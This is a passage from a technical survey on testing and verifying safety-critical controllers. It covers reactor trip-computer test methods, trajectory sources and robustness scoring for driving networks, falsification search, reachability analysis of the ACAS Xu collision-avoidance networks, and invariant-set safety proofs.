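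The 2007 method starts from CATHENA, a program that calculates how water and steam flow through a reactor and its pipes. AECL already used it for safety analysis. The engineers chose 15 accidents, including pipe breaks, power failures and losses of feedwater, that together exercise every setpoint in the tests. They then prepared the simulation results in four steps:

1. They check that each accident ends with a signal well past a setpoint. If it doesn't, they extend the signal along the course it was already following.
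2. They convert the simulated plant values into the values the computer would receive. For example, the computer adds a correction to the boiler level, so the engineers first subtract that correction from the simulated level.
3. They copy accidents to other parts of the plant. A break at one outlet pipe gives three more profiles for the matching pipes elsewhere, with related signals such as flow exchanged too. Baxter and colleagues expected this to turn the 15 simulations into about 50 baseline profiles.
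4. A program makes about 200 random variants of each baseline profile, which gives 10,000 test profiles.

In the last step, the program shifts each signal by a random amount that stays the same throughout the run, to imitate a badly calibrated instrument. It also adds fresh random noise to every value. These two changes test different things. If a pressure falls by 0.5 per cent of its normal value per second, a constant error of 1 per cent changes when the pressure appears to cross its setpoint by two seconds. Noise of the same size mostly cancels out over several readings, but it can push a single reading across the setpoint.

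The program also makes some sensors fail, permanently or intermittently, so they give impossibly high or low readings. This forces the software to run its alarm logic, which perfect signals would not trigger.

All 10,000 profiles still come from 15 simulations. Adding random noise to a simulated pipe break produces another version of the same pipe break, and if CATHENA calculates an accident wrongly, every variant of it contains that error. The method also produces about the same number of variants for each baseline profile, however likely the accident is.

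### Judging each run and starting the next

AECL's oracle is a second program that follows the trip computer's functional specification but leaves out hardware functions such as self-checks. A test computer sends each profile to the real trip computer and to the oracle in real time. It compares their outputs at the start of the run and again at the end, when it holds the inputs at their final values.

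Comparing outputs only at the start and end of a trajectory is a weak test of timing, because a trip that comes a second late still matches if it arrives before the final comparison. The oracle is also based on the same specification as the software, so if the specification gives the wrong setpoint, both programs can produce the same wrong output.

After each run, the test computer returns all inputs to normal values and keeps them there until any delayed trips have cleared. Without this pause, a trip left over from one accident could count as a correct response to the next. The computer also runs the profiles in random order.

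Between runs, feeding normal inputs to a network with memory clears only the parts of the memory that fade. To reset the rest, a tester can restart the software or restore a saved state, and should then check that the same run gives the same output whichever run came before it.

The most common cause of disagreement between the oracle and the real computer in AECL's earlier tests was a signal that stopped very close to a setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 100 and the signal ends at 99.9. The oracle receives exactly 99.9 through the test computer's memory and reports no trip. The real computer receives an electrical signal with noise of, say, 0.2 in either direction, so its output switches on and off, which engineers call chattering. The test computer records a mismatch, although both programs followed the specification for the values they received.

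AECL therefore made most profiles end far enough past the setpoint to allow for the noise. This avoids false alarms but also removes some realistic cases, because signals in a working plant can hover near a limit. To keep those cases, a tester could have the oracle accept either output while the signal is within a narrow band around the setpoint, and still check what the software does as the signal leaves the band.

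### The American test

*Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The tested digital system controls an experimental water loop in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and trips the reactor if conditions in the loop become dangerous.

One set of test trajectories started from an existing risk assessment, which lists combinations of component failures and estimates how often each occurs. The set contained 10,000 samples drawn from the 200 leading combinations in proportion to their frequency, so common accidents appeared more often than rare ones. Each sample also had its own physical details, such as the size of a pipe break or a valve closing time between 15 and 45 seconds, drawn from a range of values. The program RELAP5 then calculated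 the resulting pressures, temperatures and flows.

The chosen ranges limited what the test could find. Chu and colleagues assumed that operators would step in within 30 minutes, so they included only accidents that required a trip by then. They also excluded accidents that needed a trip within 0.3 seconds, the longest the system takes to complete a cycle. The test therefore measured how reliably the system responds to accidents it is fast enough to handle. All runs started at full reactor power. Some likelihoods were rough. The test treated a pump seizing as equally likely as a pump losing its drive, although Chu and colleagues expected seizure to be much rarer.

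Chu and colleagues used a time window as their oracle. A trip was early if it came before two of three sensors had passed the limit, and late if it came more than half a second after three consecutive sets of readings had shown this. In the first round, 964 trips came early and 27 late. The team then removed the artificial sensor noise, calibrated the equipment more accurately and measured the system's cycle time, which varied between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds. They also revised the window. In the second round, 9,939 trips fell inside it, 16 came early and 45 late.

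All 16 early trips came from one type of pressure measurement, and all 45 late trips from one type of temperature measurement. This pattern suggested small errors in the electronics between the test computer and the control system. After correcting for these errors, Chu and colleagues found that only four early trips remained, none of them early by more than 0.2 seconds, and counted no failures.

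The explanation is plausible, but they made the correction after seeing the mismatches, and a tester who keeps adjusting an oracle until it agrees with the software can dismiss a real fault. The first round also included one apparent failure to trip, which Chu and colleagues attributed to the test equipment because they couldn't reproduce it. But the clocks of the two computers were not synchronised, so repeating the same file could give the system slightly different readings, and a fault that depended on exact timing might also fail to reappear.

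| Step | AECL | Advanced Test Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 15 accident simulations | 200 combinations of component failures |
| Choice of accidents | About 200 variants of each baseline profile | Sampled by estimated frequency |
| Length of a run | About ten seconds to three minutes | About ten seconds to 30 minutes |
| Oracle | Second program, compared at start and end | Time window for the trip |
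| Return to normal | Until delayed trips clear | Two seconds of normal inputs |

### When replay is enough

Both groups calculated their trajectories in advance and fed them to the real computer. This is sound for a shutdown system because the computer does not affect the plant until it trips. Until then, the plant follows $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, 0)$ whatever software is running, where $u_k = 0$ means "no trip". The precomputed inputs are therefore the ones the computer would receive in a real accident of that kind. The run can end once the computer trips, because the tester then knows when it acted.

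Chu and colleagues had to switch off the shutdown logic in their plant model. Otherwise the simulated reactor would have shut down at the correct moment, and the rest of the recording would have shown the shutdown. With the logic off, the signals continue as if no trip had occurred, which is what a slow computer would receive.

The Idaho system also adjusts flow and temperature continuously during normal operation. Chu and colleagues tested the system's safety functions but not these control functions. They fed 14 simulated signals to the safety functions and gave the system's other inputs fixed dummy values, which they acknowledge may have affected its internal state. A replay could have shown what the control functions would command, but the recorded temperature would have stayed the same whether they opened a valve or closed it.

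If a neural network replaced the trip computer, the replay would still be valid up to the first trip. The same holds for a network that only triggers emergency braking while a human drives. A network that steers in every cycle soon takes the system off any recorded trajectory, so testing it requires a real or simulated plant that responds to its outputs.

### Sources of trajectories for learned controllers

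Operating records are realistic, but they contain few emergencies. Strigini and Littlewood imagine a plant in which the conditions for a shutdown have occurred only ten times. Its records provide ten realistic tests of a new shutdown system, which are worth running but far too few. Driving records also lack most of the positions that a driving network's own errors would lead to.

A physics simulation uses equations for the plant to calculate how it responds to each command. Strigini and Littlewood describe a test arrangement with one simulator for the plant and another for its surroundings, such as the wind around a missile. The oracle can then check the real requirement, such as keeping a temperature within bounds, without relying on the software's detailed specification. But if the simulator and the software share a misunderstanding of the plant, the test will not reveal it.

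Disturbances need a realistic order in time as well as realistic sizes. A gust that keeps pushing a car in one direction moves it much further than equally strong pushes in random directions. Strigini and Littlewood suggest generating such disturbances with a Markov chain, a random process in which the probability of each possible next value depends on the current one. The tester can then choose how long gusts usually last.

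**Scenarios with adjustable parameters** describe a situation with a few numbers, such as the speed of a car ahead and the moment it brakes. A tester can vary these numbers systematically and repeat any run. Ul Haq and colleagues tested their steering networks in 90 such scenarios. Other road users may follow a fixed script, respond to a trigger or follow a driver model, but they never do anything outside the script or model.

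*DriveE2E* takes its traffic from more than 100 hours of video recorded by roadside cameras at 15 intersections in Beijing. Cameras mounted high up capture vehicles that would be hidden from a single car. The researchers chose 800 traffic scenes and loaded them into a driving simulator. They discarded recordings with low quality scores, which depended partly on whether road users obeyed traffic rules. This may have removed some of the reckless drivers that a safety test should include.

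The other vehicles keep to their recorded paths, which can produce misleading collisions. Suppose a recorded vehicle is ten metres behind the test car at the same speed. If the test car brakes at 3 metres per second squared where its original driver didn't, the vehicle behind hits it after about 2.6 seconds. A real driver in that vehicle might have braked in time, so the collision is weak evidence about the network.

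*DriveE2E* gives several reasons for accepting this. Simulating reactions for every road user at a busy intersection would take too much computation, and existing models of reactive traffic can behave unstably there. There is also no reliable standard for judging whether a simulated reaction is realistic. Reactive traffic can also distort a test in the other direction. If every simulated driver brakes for a car that pulls out dangerously, the network avoids collisions it would have caused on a real road.

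Neural rendering uses a trained model to reconstruct a recorded drive and produce new camera images when the test car leaves the recorded path. AlpaSim and several of the 2025 and 2026 systems in earlier sections use it. The images can look more like the original road than a conventional simulator's, but they become less reliable away from the places the camera visited. *DriveE2E* states that images from new viewpoints are not yet good enough for closed-loop tests, but gives no experiment to support this. Rendering does not determine how other road users move, so a system can keep them on their recorded paths or let a traffic model steer them.

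In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer receives signals from a simulator that runs in real time and responds to the computer's commands. This exposes delays, such as the one-cycle delay that made the car in an earlier example oscillate. The test leaves out the real plant and usually the real sensors. Because the simulator must keep pace with the computer, an hour of driving takes an hour to test.

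Track tests use the real vehicle, with its tyres, motors and cameras. Other road users are usually padded dummies on programmed platforms or drivers who follow instructions, so their reactions are limited. A track also has few road layouts, and the tester has to wait for rain or fog unless the site can produce it.

| Source | Does the plant respond to the network? | Do other road users react? | What is missing |
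|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed records | No | No | Effects of the network's own commands |
| Adjustable scenarios in a simulator | Yes | By script or driver model | Behaviour that nobody wrote or modelled |
| Recorded traffic in a simulator | Yes | No | Responses to the test car |
| Neural rendering of recorded drives | Yes | Depends on the traffic model | Reliable images far from the recorded path |
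| Hardware in the loop | Yes, in simulation | As in the simulator used | The real plant and surroundings |
| Track test | Yes | Dummies or instructed drivers | Variety, especially rare dangers |

Other people react naturally only on public roads, where a tester can't safely create an emergency or repeat it exactly. Development teams therefore often combine sources, for example by running many scenarios in a simulator and repeating a few on a track. If the simulator and track results differ for the same scenario, the simulator may need correcting before teams can rely much on its other results.

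### Scoring a whole run

A steering network has many acceptable outputs in each situation, so the oracle has to check what happens to the car. Testers therefore write each requirement as a statement about the whole run. For a trip computer, a second copy of the specification can serve as the oracle, because each situation has one right output.

Suppose a car must always stay more than 2 metres from the car ahead. If $d_k$ is the distance at reading $k$, the margin at that reading is $d_k - 2$. The run is only as good as its worst moment, so its score is

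$$\rho_1 = \min_k\,(d_k - 2).$$

Now suppose the car should also settle at a following distance of 3 metres within 5 seconds. A tester first has to say what "settle" means. Here it means that the distance is within 0.3 metres of the target at 5 seconds and stays there until the end of the run. This requirement also gets its score from its worst moment, but only readings from 5 seconds onwards count:

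$$\rho_2 = \min_{t_k \ge 5}\,\big(0.3 - |d_k - 3|\big).$$

Each $\rho$ is a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfied (positive) or violated (negative) a requirement. The table shows one short run, with all values except time in metres.

| Time (s) | Distance | Margin above 2 m | Margin for settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | – |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | – |
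| 3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | – |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | – |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The scores are $\rho_1 = 0.4$ and $\rho_2 = 0.2$. If the car must meet both requirements, the run's score is the smaller of the two, 0.2. If meeting either is enough, the score is the larger, 0.4. For a requirement that something happens at least once, such as reaching a parking bay within a minute, the tester uses the score at the best moment in the period instead of the worst. Testers can write longer requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on signals over time, and score them by combining these rules.

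Swapping the readings at 3 and 7 seconds would leave the first score at 0.4. The second would drop to −0.3, because the car would be only 2.4 metres from the car ahead when it should have settled.

A robustness score also helps with false mismatches like those AECL had near its setpoints. If every distance reading is accurate to within 0.1 metres, neither score can be wrong by more than 0.1. A tester can then trust the verdict on a run that scores 0.4 and look more closely at one that scores 0.05. An automated search can use the scores too, because they show which of two passing runs came closer to failing.

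Readings taken too far apart in time can make a run look safer than it was. Suppose the distance can change by at most 1.5 metres per second. Between the readings of 2.4 and 2.6 metres, the distance could have dropped to 1.75 metres and risen again, which would violate the first requirement. With ten readings a second, it could drop at most 7.5 centimetres below the lower of two neighbouring readings.

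To compare requirements measured in different units, a tester needs a common scale. For the TaxiNet aircraft, the tester can divide each value by its limit and subtract the result from 1 to get a margin. If the aircraft gets as far as 6 metres from the centre line, with a limit of 8, the margin is $1 - 6/8 = 0.25$. If it turns at most 14 degrees, with a limit of 35, the margin is 0.6. The run's score is the smaller margin, 0.25. A different scale could change which run looks worse, but it would not change which runs pass.

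A score based on the worst moment of a trajectory doesn't measure how long a violation lasted. A car that comes 20 centimetres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that stays that close for ten seconds. If duration matters, the tester has to include it in the requirement.

A score also doesn't measure anything the tester left out. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two paths that are similarly far from the expert's, one smooth and the other with needless hard braking. A limit on deceleration would separate them. A driving test also needs a requirement on progress, because a car that never moves keeps a safe distance from stationary obstacles. Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a driver gave way at the right moment or changed lanes naturally. Some researchers judge such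 qualities with a model trained on people's choices between pairs of drives, but this model can also be wrong, so a tester has to check it before using it as an oracle.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a list of possibilities that a test set exercises. AECL's list included every setpoint in the tests and every instrument loop that could cause a trip. Ul Haq and colleagues covered every compatible pair of scenario attribute values. Both lists describe the test conditions, and a tester can check them before the first run.

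A simple way to measure trajectory coverage is to divide the range of each state variable into intervals and count how many combinations of intervals, or cells, the runs visit. This can show that no run brought the car near the edge of its lane at high speed, but it doesn't show how the car reached the cells it did visit or what it did next, and the right output can depend on both.

The Idaho system gives a clear example. One of its temperature channels trips above 510 degrees Fahrenheit and stays tripped until the temperature is no longer above 508. This gap stops the trip from switching on and off when the temperature hovers near the limit. Take readings in whole degrees and a channel that starts untripped:

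| Last three readings | Has the channel passed 510? | Correct output at the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 509, 510, 509 | No | No trip |
| 511, 510, 509 | Yes | Trip |

A run that heats the loop steadily from 500 to 515 degrees visits every temperature in that range but does not test whether the trip stays on as the loop cools. Covering every pair of successive readings is not enough either, because the channel can receive 510 and then 509 whether or not it has already tripped. The tester needs to cover sequences of at least three readings, or a list of states that includes whether the channel has tripped.

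Adding the memory to the list works here because it has only two values. A recurrent network's memory may consist of hundreds of numbers, so nobody can list the combinations that matter. Counting input sequences avoids this problem, but their number grows quickly with length. The earlier example with 100 possible frames has up to 900 pairs and about 39 billion sequences of ten. Testers therefore usually cover short sequences and choose longer ones for particular reasons, such as the repeated label changes in the Tempe collision.

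Another measure is how far any possible run can be from the nearest one in the test set. A tester can define the distance between two runs as the largest difference between their states at the same moment. This distance takes the order of events into account, but closely spaced starting states don't always give closely spaced runs. Suppose two cars start one centimetre apart. If the loop multiplies that offset by 0.9 in each cycle, they soon follow nearly the same path. If it multiplies the offset by 1.05, they are about 1.3 metres apart after 100 cycles, and an untested run that starts between them may pass through states far from either.

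In a closed loop, the tester can't choose the missing sequences directly, because they depend partly on the network's commands. A cell may be empty because those commands always keep the system out of it, or because no test has reached it yet. Counting visited cells can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to search for a run that reaches the cell or prove that none exists.

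## Searching for failing trajectories and proving there are none

Falsification is an automated search for a trajectory that violates a requirement. The search controls the starting state and the disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and works as follows:

1. Choose a starting state and a series of disturbances within set limits.
2. Simulate the closed loop.
3. Compute the run's robustness score.
4. If the score is below zero, stop and report the run as a failure.
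5. Otherwise, change the starting state or the disturbances in a way that should lower the score, and return to step 2.

If no run scores below zero, the search ends when it runs out of time or simulations. Methods differ mainly in step 5. Random search ignores the earlier runs. Simulated annealing makes random changes and keeps those that lower the score. Early on, it also keeps some that raise the score, to avoid settling too soon on a run where no small change lowers the score.

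### Finding the worst series of gusts

The order of the disturbances can matter more than their size. Take the car whose steering corrections come one cycle late, with the intended correction strength of 0.9, and let a gust $w_t$ of up to one centimetre push it sideways in each cycle:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.9\,x_{t-1} + w_t.$$

| Gusts of one centimetre over 20 cycles | Offset of a car that starts on its line |
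|---|---|
| Always to the left | Never more than 2.1 cm |
| Left or right at random | Typically 2.5 cm at the end |
| Timed to match the car's own swing | 9.9 cm at the end |

Random search would find the timed series of gusts, or its mirror image, about once in 500,000 runs. Gradient-based search finds it by calculating how much each gust affects the final offset.

The calculation starts at the moment $t_*$ when the run comes closest to failing. Let $z$ be the nearest state that would violate the requirement. Let the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ describe how the next state depends on small changes in the present state and the present disturbance. The search then works backwards through the run:

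$$\lambda_{t_*} = x_{t_*} - z, \qquad \lambda_t = A_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}, \qquad w_t \leftarrow w_t - h\,B_t^{\top}\lambda_{t+1}.$$

The vector $\lambda$ carries the remaining distance to failure back in time, and $h$ is the size of the adjustment. The delayed car needs only one simulation and one backward calculation because its equation is linear. With a neural network in the loop, $A_t$ and $B_t$ change whenever the run changes, so the search takes small steps and repeats the calculation.

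In *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018), Yaghoubi and Fainekos use a continuous-time version of this method. Their simulation software supplies the matrices, so the tester doesn't have to write out the equations of the plant or the network. They tested it on a simulated steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run, and the search could vary the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01.

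From three starting guesses, gradient search alone lowered the score from about 0.2 to about 0.0003 but never below zero. It moves downhill from where it starts, so it can stop at a point that is lowest only in its neighbourhood. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined it with methods that also try distant points, and ran each version 50 times.

| Search method | Runs of the search that found a failure | Average number of simulations |
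|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 |

The failures were slight. On average, the pressure left its 0.5-wide permitted band by less than 0.002. A tester has to let the search continue past the first score below zero to find out how severe the failures can become.

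### Aiming at a chosen state or the likeliest failure

Sensitivity describes how far a run moves when its starting state moves. In the loop that keeps 90 per cent of an offset per cycle, about 12 per cent of any change at the start is left after 20 cycles. To move the car by ten centimetres at cycle 20, a tester must move its starting position by 82 centimetres. In the loop that multiplies offsets by 1.05 per cycle, moving the start by 3.8 centimetres is enough.

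In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala (2020) train a second neural network to estimate this inverse sensitivity, usually from 30 or 50 simulated runs. The tester chooses a target state and a time. The method simulates a run from a random starting state and measures the gap between the target and the state reached at that time. It then uses the second network to estimate how to move the starting state, and simulates again from the new one. For a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller, five rounds reduced the gap to between 2 and 13 per cent of its original size, depending on the target.

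The method looks for failures by aiming at random points in the unsafe region. The trained network is still usable if the designer later moves the boundary of that region. Goyal and Duggirala found failures with fewer simulations than the established falsification tool S-TaLiRo in some examples, while S-TaLiRo was faster in others. Training the second network took from ten minutes to nearly two hours per system. Their method varies only the starting state, so it could not find the timed gusts in the earlier example.

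Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely failure rather than the first or the worst. The tester gives each disturbance a probability. A learning algorithm then chooses disturbances step by step and receives a higher reward for likely ones. If a run ends without a failure, the algorithm receives a penalty based on how far the run was from failing.

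Suppose the delayed car fails if it is ten centimetres off its line after 20 cycles, and gusts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one centimetre. The likelihood of a series of gusts is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum w_t^2)$, with $w_t$ in centimetres. A single ten-centimetre gust near the end causes the failure and has a sum of squares of 100. Twenty well-timed gusts of equal strength also cause it, and their sum is 20.4. The most likely failing series has a sum of 15.4. Its strongest gusts come in the cycles where they have the most effect, and none is above 1.6 centimetres. This series is about 12 times as likely as the series of equal gusts and $10^{18}$ times as likely as the single large gust.

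A developer with many failures can use this ranking to decide which to fix first. But the ranking depends on the assumed probabilities. If real gusts persist for several seconds, a model that assumes independent gusts will rank the failures wrongly.

### When the search finds nothing

In the steam condenser experiment, random search and simulated annealing each ran about 30,000 simulations without finding a failure. Searches with gradient steps found one within the same limits every time. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that the method found no failure with that budget and within those limits, and it doesn't cover values outside them, such as a steam flow of 4.02.

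A search whose lowest score is 0.2 gives more reassurance than one whose lowest score is 0.0003, especially if several methods agree. But a narrow failure region can lie among runs with high scores, and then the scores don't help the search find it.

Goyal and Duggirala argue that sensitivity estimates can help explain why a search found no failing trajectory, because the designer can use them to see how far the starting states would have to move before a run could enter the unsafe region. The estimates come from a trained network and can be wrong, so they don't prove the system safe either.

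### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis replaces the single simulated run with a set of runs. Each turn of the loop has five steps:

1. Take a set that contains every state the plant could be in.
2. Compute all the inputs the network could receive from those states.
3. Compute all the commands it could return.
4. Compute every state the plant could enter before the next command.
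5. If this new set avoids the unsafe states, return to step 1 with it.

The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so the software encloses them in simpler, larger sets called over-approximations. If these larger sets contain no unsafe state, every run from the starting set is safe for the period computed. If they do contain one, the result is inconclusive, because that state may be unreachable.

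The excess grows because each cycle starts from the enlarged set that the previous cycle produced. Suppose a car's offset lies between −1 and 1 metre, and the network removes a tenth of it per cycle. After one cycle, the true range shrinks to between −0.9 and 0.9. A simple program records only that the offset lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.1 and 0.1, not how the correction depends on the offset. It therefore has to include the case where the offset is 1 and the correction increases it, so its range grows to between −1.1 and 1.1. After 50 cycles, the true range extends about 5 millimetres either side of zero, and the computed range extends about 117 metres.

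The shape used to enclose the states can cause a similar problem. If a plant turns a square set of states by 45 degrees in each cycle and the software encloses the result in an upright square, the enclosing square becomes 1.41 times as wide each time. After eight cycles, the actual set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide.

Better tools keep the link between state and command. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, use star sets, which write every state as

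$$x = c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m,$$

with a fixed centre $c$, fixed directions $v_i$ and limits on the numbers $\alpha_i$. If the command depends linearly on the state, the software writes it with the same $\alpha_i$, so an offset of 1 always goes with its own correction. Curved motion still needs approximation. Where a network could return different commands for different parts of a set, the software splits the set and follows each part separately. Smaller sets need less approximation, but their number can multiply with every turn of the loop.

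### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it either advises the aircraft it protects, called the ownship, to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports that the ownship is clear of conflict. The other aircraft is called the intruder. A near mid-air collision occurs when the two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

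The original design looks up its advice in tables, which take up about 2 gigabytes even after engineers reduced their size. Because certified aircraft computers may not have that much storage, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in about 5 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network runs. The system therefore has memory, so the same positions and speeds can lead to different advice.

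These networks became a standard test case for proving properties of a network alone. Under one of the ten usual properties, the network must not report that the ownship is clear of conflict when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight at it, with both aircraft at more than 950 feet per second.

A network can satisfy this property everywhere without preventing any collisions. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, the strongest turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. To avoid a near mid-air collision at the same altitude, the ownship would have needed to start turning many seconds earlier, and the property doesn't cover those earlier states. The system can also change its advice from one second to the next, so a later advisory may cancel a correct one.

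Manzanas Lopez and colleagues applied reachability analysis to ten complete encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. With one tool, they varied the ownship's starting position by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other, and found all ten encounters safe. With a second tool, they found the same for much smaller sets of starting positions. In one tail chase, the sets kept splitting and the second tool ran out of memory when both coordinates varied, so the researchers varied only one. They fixed the speeds and headings in every encounter. Both aircraft also flew at the same altitude, so the analysis involved only five of the 45 networks.

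### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the system safe for all permitted speeds and directions. Collision states occupy a tiny part of the space of possible encounters, so they started there and worked backwards:

1. They divided all the collision states into cells. Four cells for position, 11 for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, five previous advisories and two cases of vertical motion make 1,267,200 combinations.
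2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because for a fixed rate of turn the aircraft's motion follows linear equations that also work backwards.
3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid and ran the network on each rounded state. If it gave a different advisory from the one that leads to the collision, they discarded the state.
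4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 from the remaining states. If none remained, no run led to that cell. If one lay more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, they had a complete run from a permitted start to a collision.
5. They replayed that start with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the researchers only had to run the networks, not analyse their internal calculations. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the ownship followed all advice immediately and turned exactly as told, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight.

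The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four of these collisions in detail. The last column below, calculated from the starting states they give, shows how far apart the aircraft would have been if the ownship had never turned.

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Separation with the system's advice | Separation on a straight course |
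|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast intruder from the side | 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | About 490 ft |
| Fast intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | About 4,300 ft |
| Fast ownship, different altitudes at first | 964 | 1,198 | 499 ft | About 56,000 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | Under 500 ft | About 75 ft |

In the second encounter, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. In the third, the intruder would have crossed the ownship's path while the two were still at different altitudes. The system kept turning the ownship right for over a minute, which brought it close to the intruder just as they lost vertical separation.

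The fourth encounter shows a fault at a single input boundary. When an intruder is on the line directly behind the aircraft, its angle can be written as either 180 or −180 degrees. As the intruder crossed that line, the network's input jumped between these values and its advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. Single-point tests on both sides of the line could reveal the change in advice, but only the rest of the run shows the collision that follows.

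All four collisions occur at speeds within the system's permitted range, but three involve an intruder flying near the speed of sound, which is unusual. The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

Bak and Tran also simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches probably contained none. In all 150 million of these encounters, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an ownship flying at 964 feet per second.

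Random simulation is easier to extend to harder conditions. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters over the full range of speeds and headings, and about eight ended in a collision. When the intruder turned steadily instead of flying straight, the number rose to between 400 and 600, depending on the turn. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight does not cover these cases.

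For an ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions. The proof required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a computer with 128 virtual processors. It would apply to an aircraft whose software rounded the state this way before running the networks, but not to the original networks, which can give different advice between grid points.

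The proof also checks separation only once a second. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, and the danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the computed sets could extend the method to continuous time.

### Checking single steps instead of whole runs

Some safety proofs need no test trajectories at all, which is the most serious objection to trajectory testing. Suppose an engineer can find a set $S$ of states with three properties:

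1. $S$ contains every permitted starting state.
2. $S$ contains no unsafe state.
3. From every state in $S$, the controller's command leads to a next state that is also in $S$.

The first state of any run is in $S$. By the third property, so is the second state, and therefore the third, and so on. No run can reach an unsafe state, however long it lasts. Engineers call $S$ an invariant set. The third property involves only a state and the one that follows it, so a tester can check the states separately and in any order, like test points.

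A car that follows another at constant speed gives a simple example. Let $p$ be the gap in metres, $v \ge 0$ the speed at which it is closing, and $B$ the strongest braking available. The car needs a distance of $v^2/2B$ to stop closing the gap, so $S$ can be all states with

$$p - \frac{v^2}{2B} > 0.$$

If the car brakes fully for a time $T$, the gap becomes $p - vT + BT^2/2$ and the closing speed becomes $v - BT$. Putting these into the formula gives $p - v^2/2B$ again, so full braking always keeps the car in $S$. Any other command is safe if the formula is still positive at the end of the control period.

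Suppose $B = 5$ metres per second squared, $v = 10$ metres per second and the control period is 0.1 seconds. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared at a gap of 12 metres, the gap at the end of the period is 10.99 metres. The vehicle then needs 10.40 metres to stop, so the command is acceptable. From a gap of 11.2 metres, the same command leaves only 10.19 metres and breaks the rule. The tester can reject it without simulating the rest of the drive.

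### A proof without a time limit

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, NeurIPS 2024) turns this argument into a general method. The method starts with a rule that defines which commands are acceptable in each state, and a proof that any controller following the rule keeps the plant safe indefinitely. The software then has to check only the network, by showing that its command satisfies the rule in every state of the invariant set. Such rules often contain products and squares, like the braking formula, which most tools for checking networks can't handle. The software first replaces them with straight-line approximations, then checks any apparent violation exactly.

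They applied it to networks for a related vertical collision avoidance system, which advises aircraft to climb or descend. The intruder flew level, and they left clear-of-conflict advisories out of the analysis.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time for the full check |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb, or do not descend | Proved safe | About 20 minutes each |
| Any of six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | Unsafe commands found | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

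In one unsafe case, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advised a descent, and a near mid-air collision occurred six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, a partial check found unsafe commands even after the two advisories in the first row.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a simulated airship in wind. The network performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its range, because certain unlikely winds could drive the airship off course. They found this only by trying to prove the network safe.

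These methods remain limited to small networks. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak judged that the available tools could not produce a full closed-loop proof for the original ACAS Xu networks. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had checked by 2024 had 270 hidden units of the type their software handles. Networks that steer from camera images, such as the one by Bojarski and colleagues, are much larger.

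### What the one-step check costs

The one-step check still depends on the closed loop, because the tester has to know where a command leads. A held-out test set doesn't contain that information, so the tester needs a model of the plant, and an error in that model can invalidate the proof.

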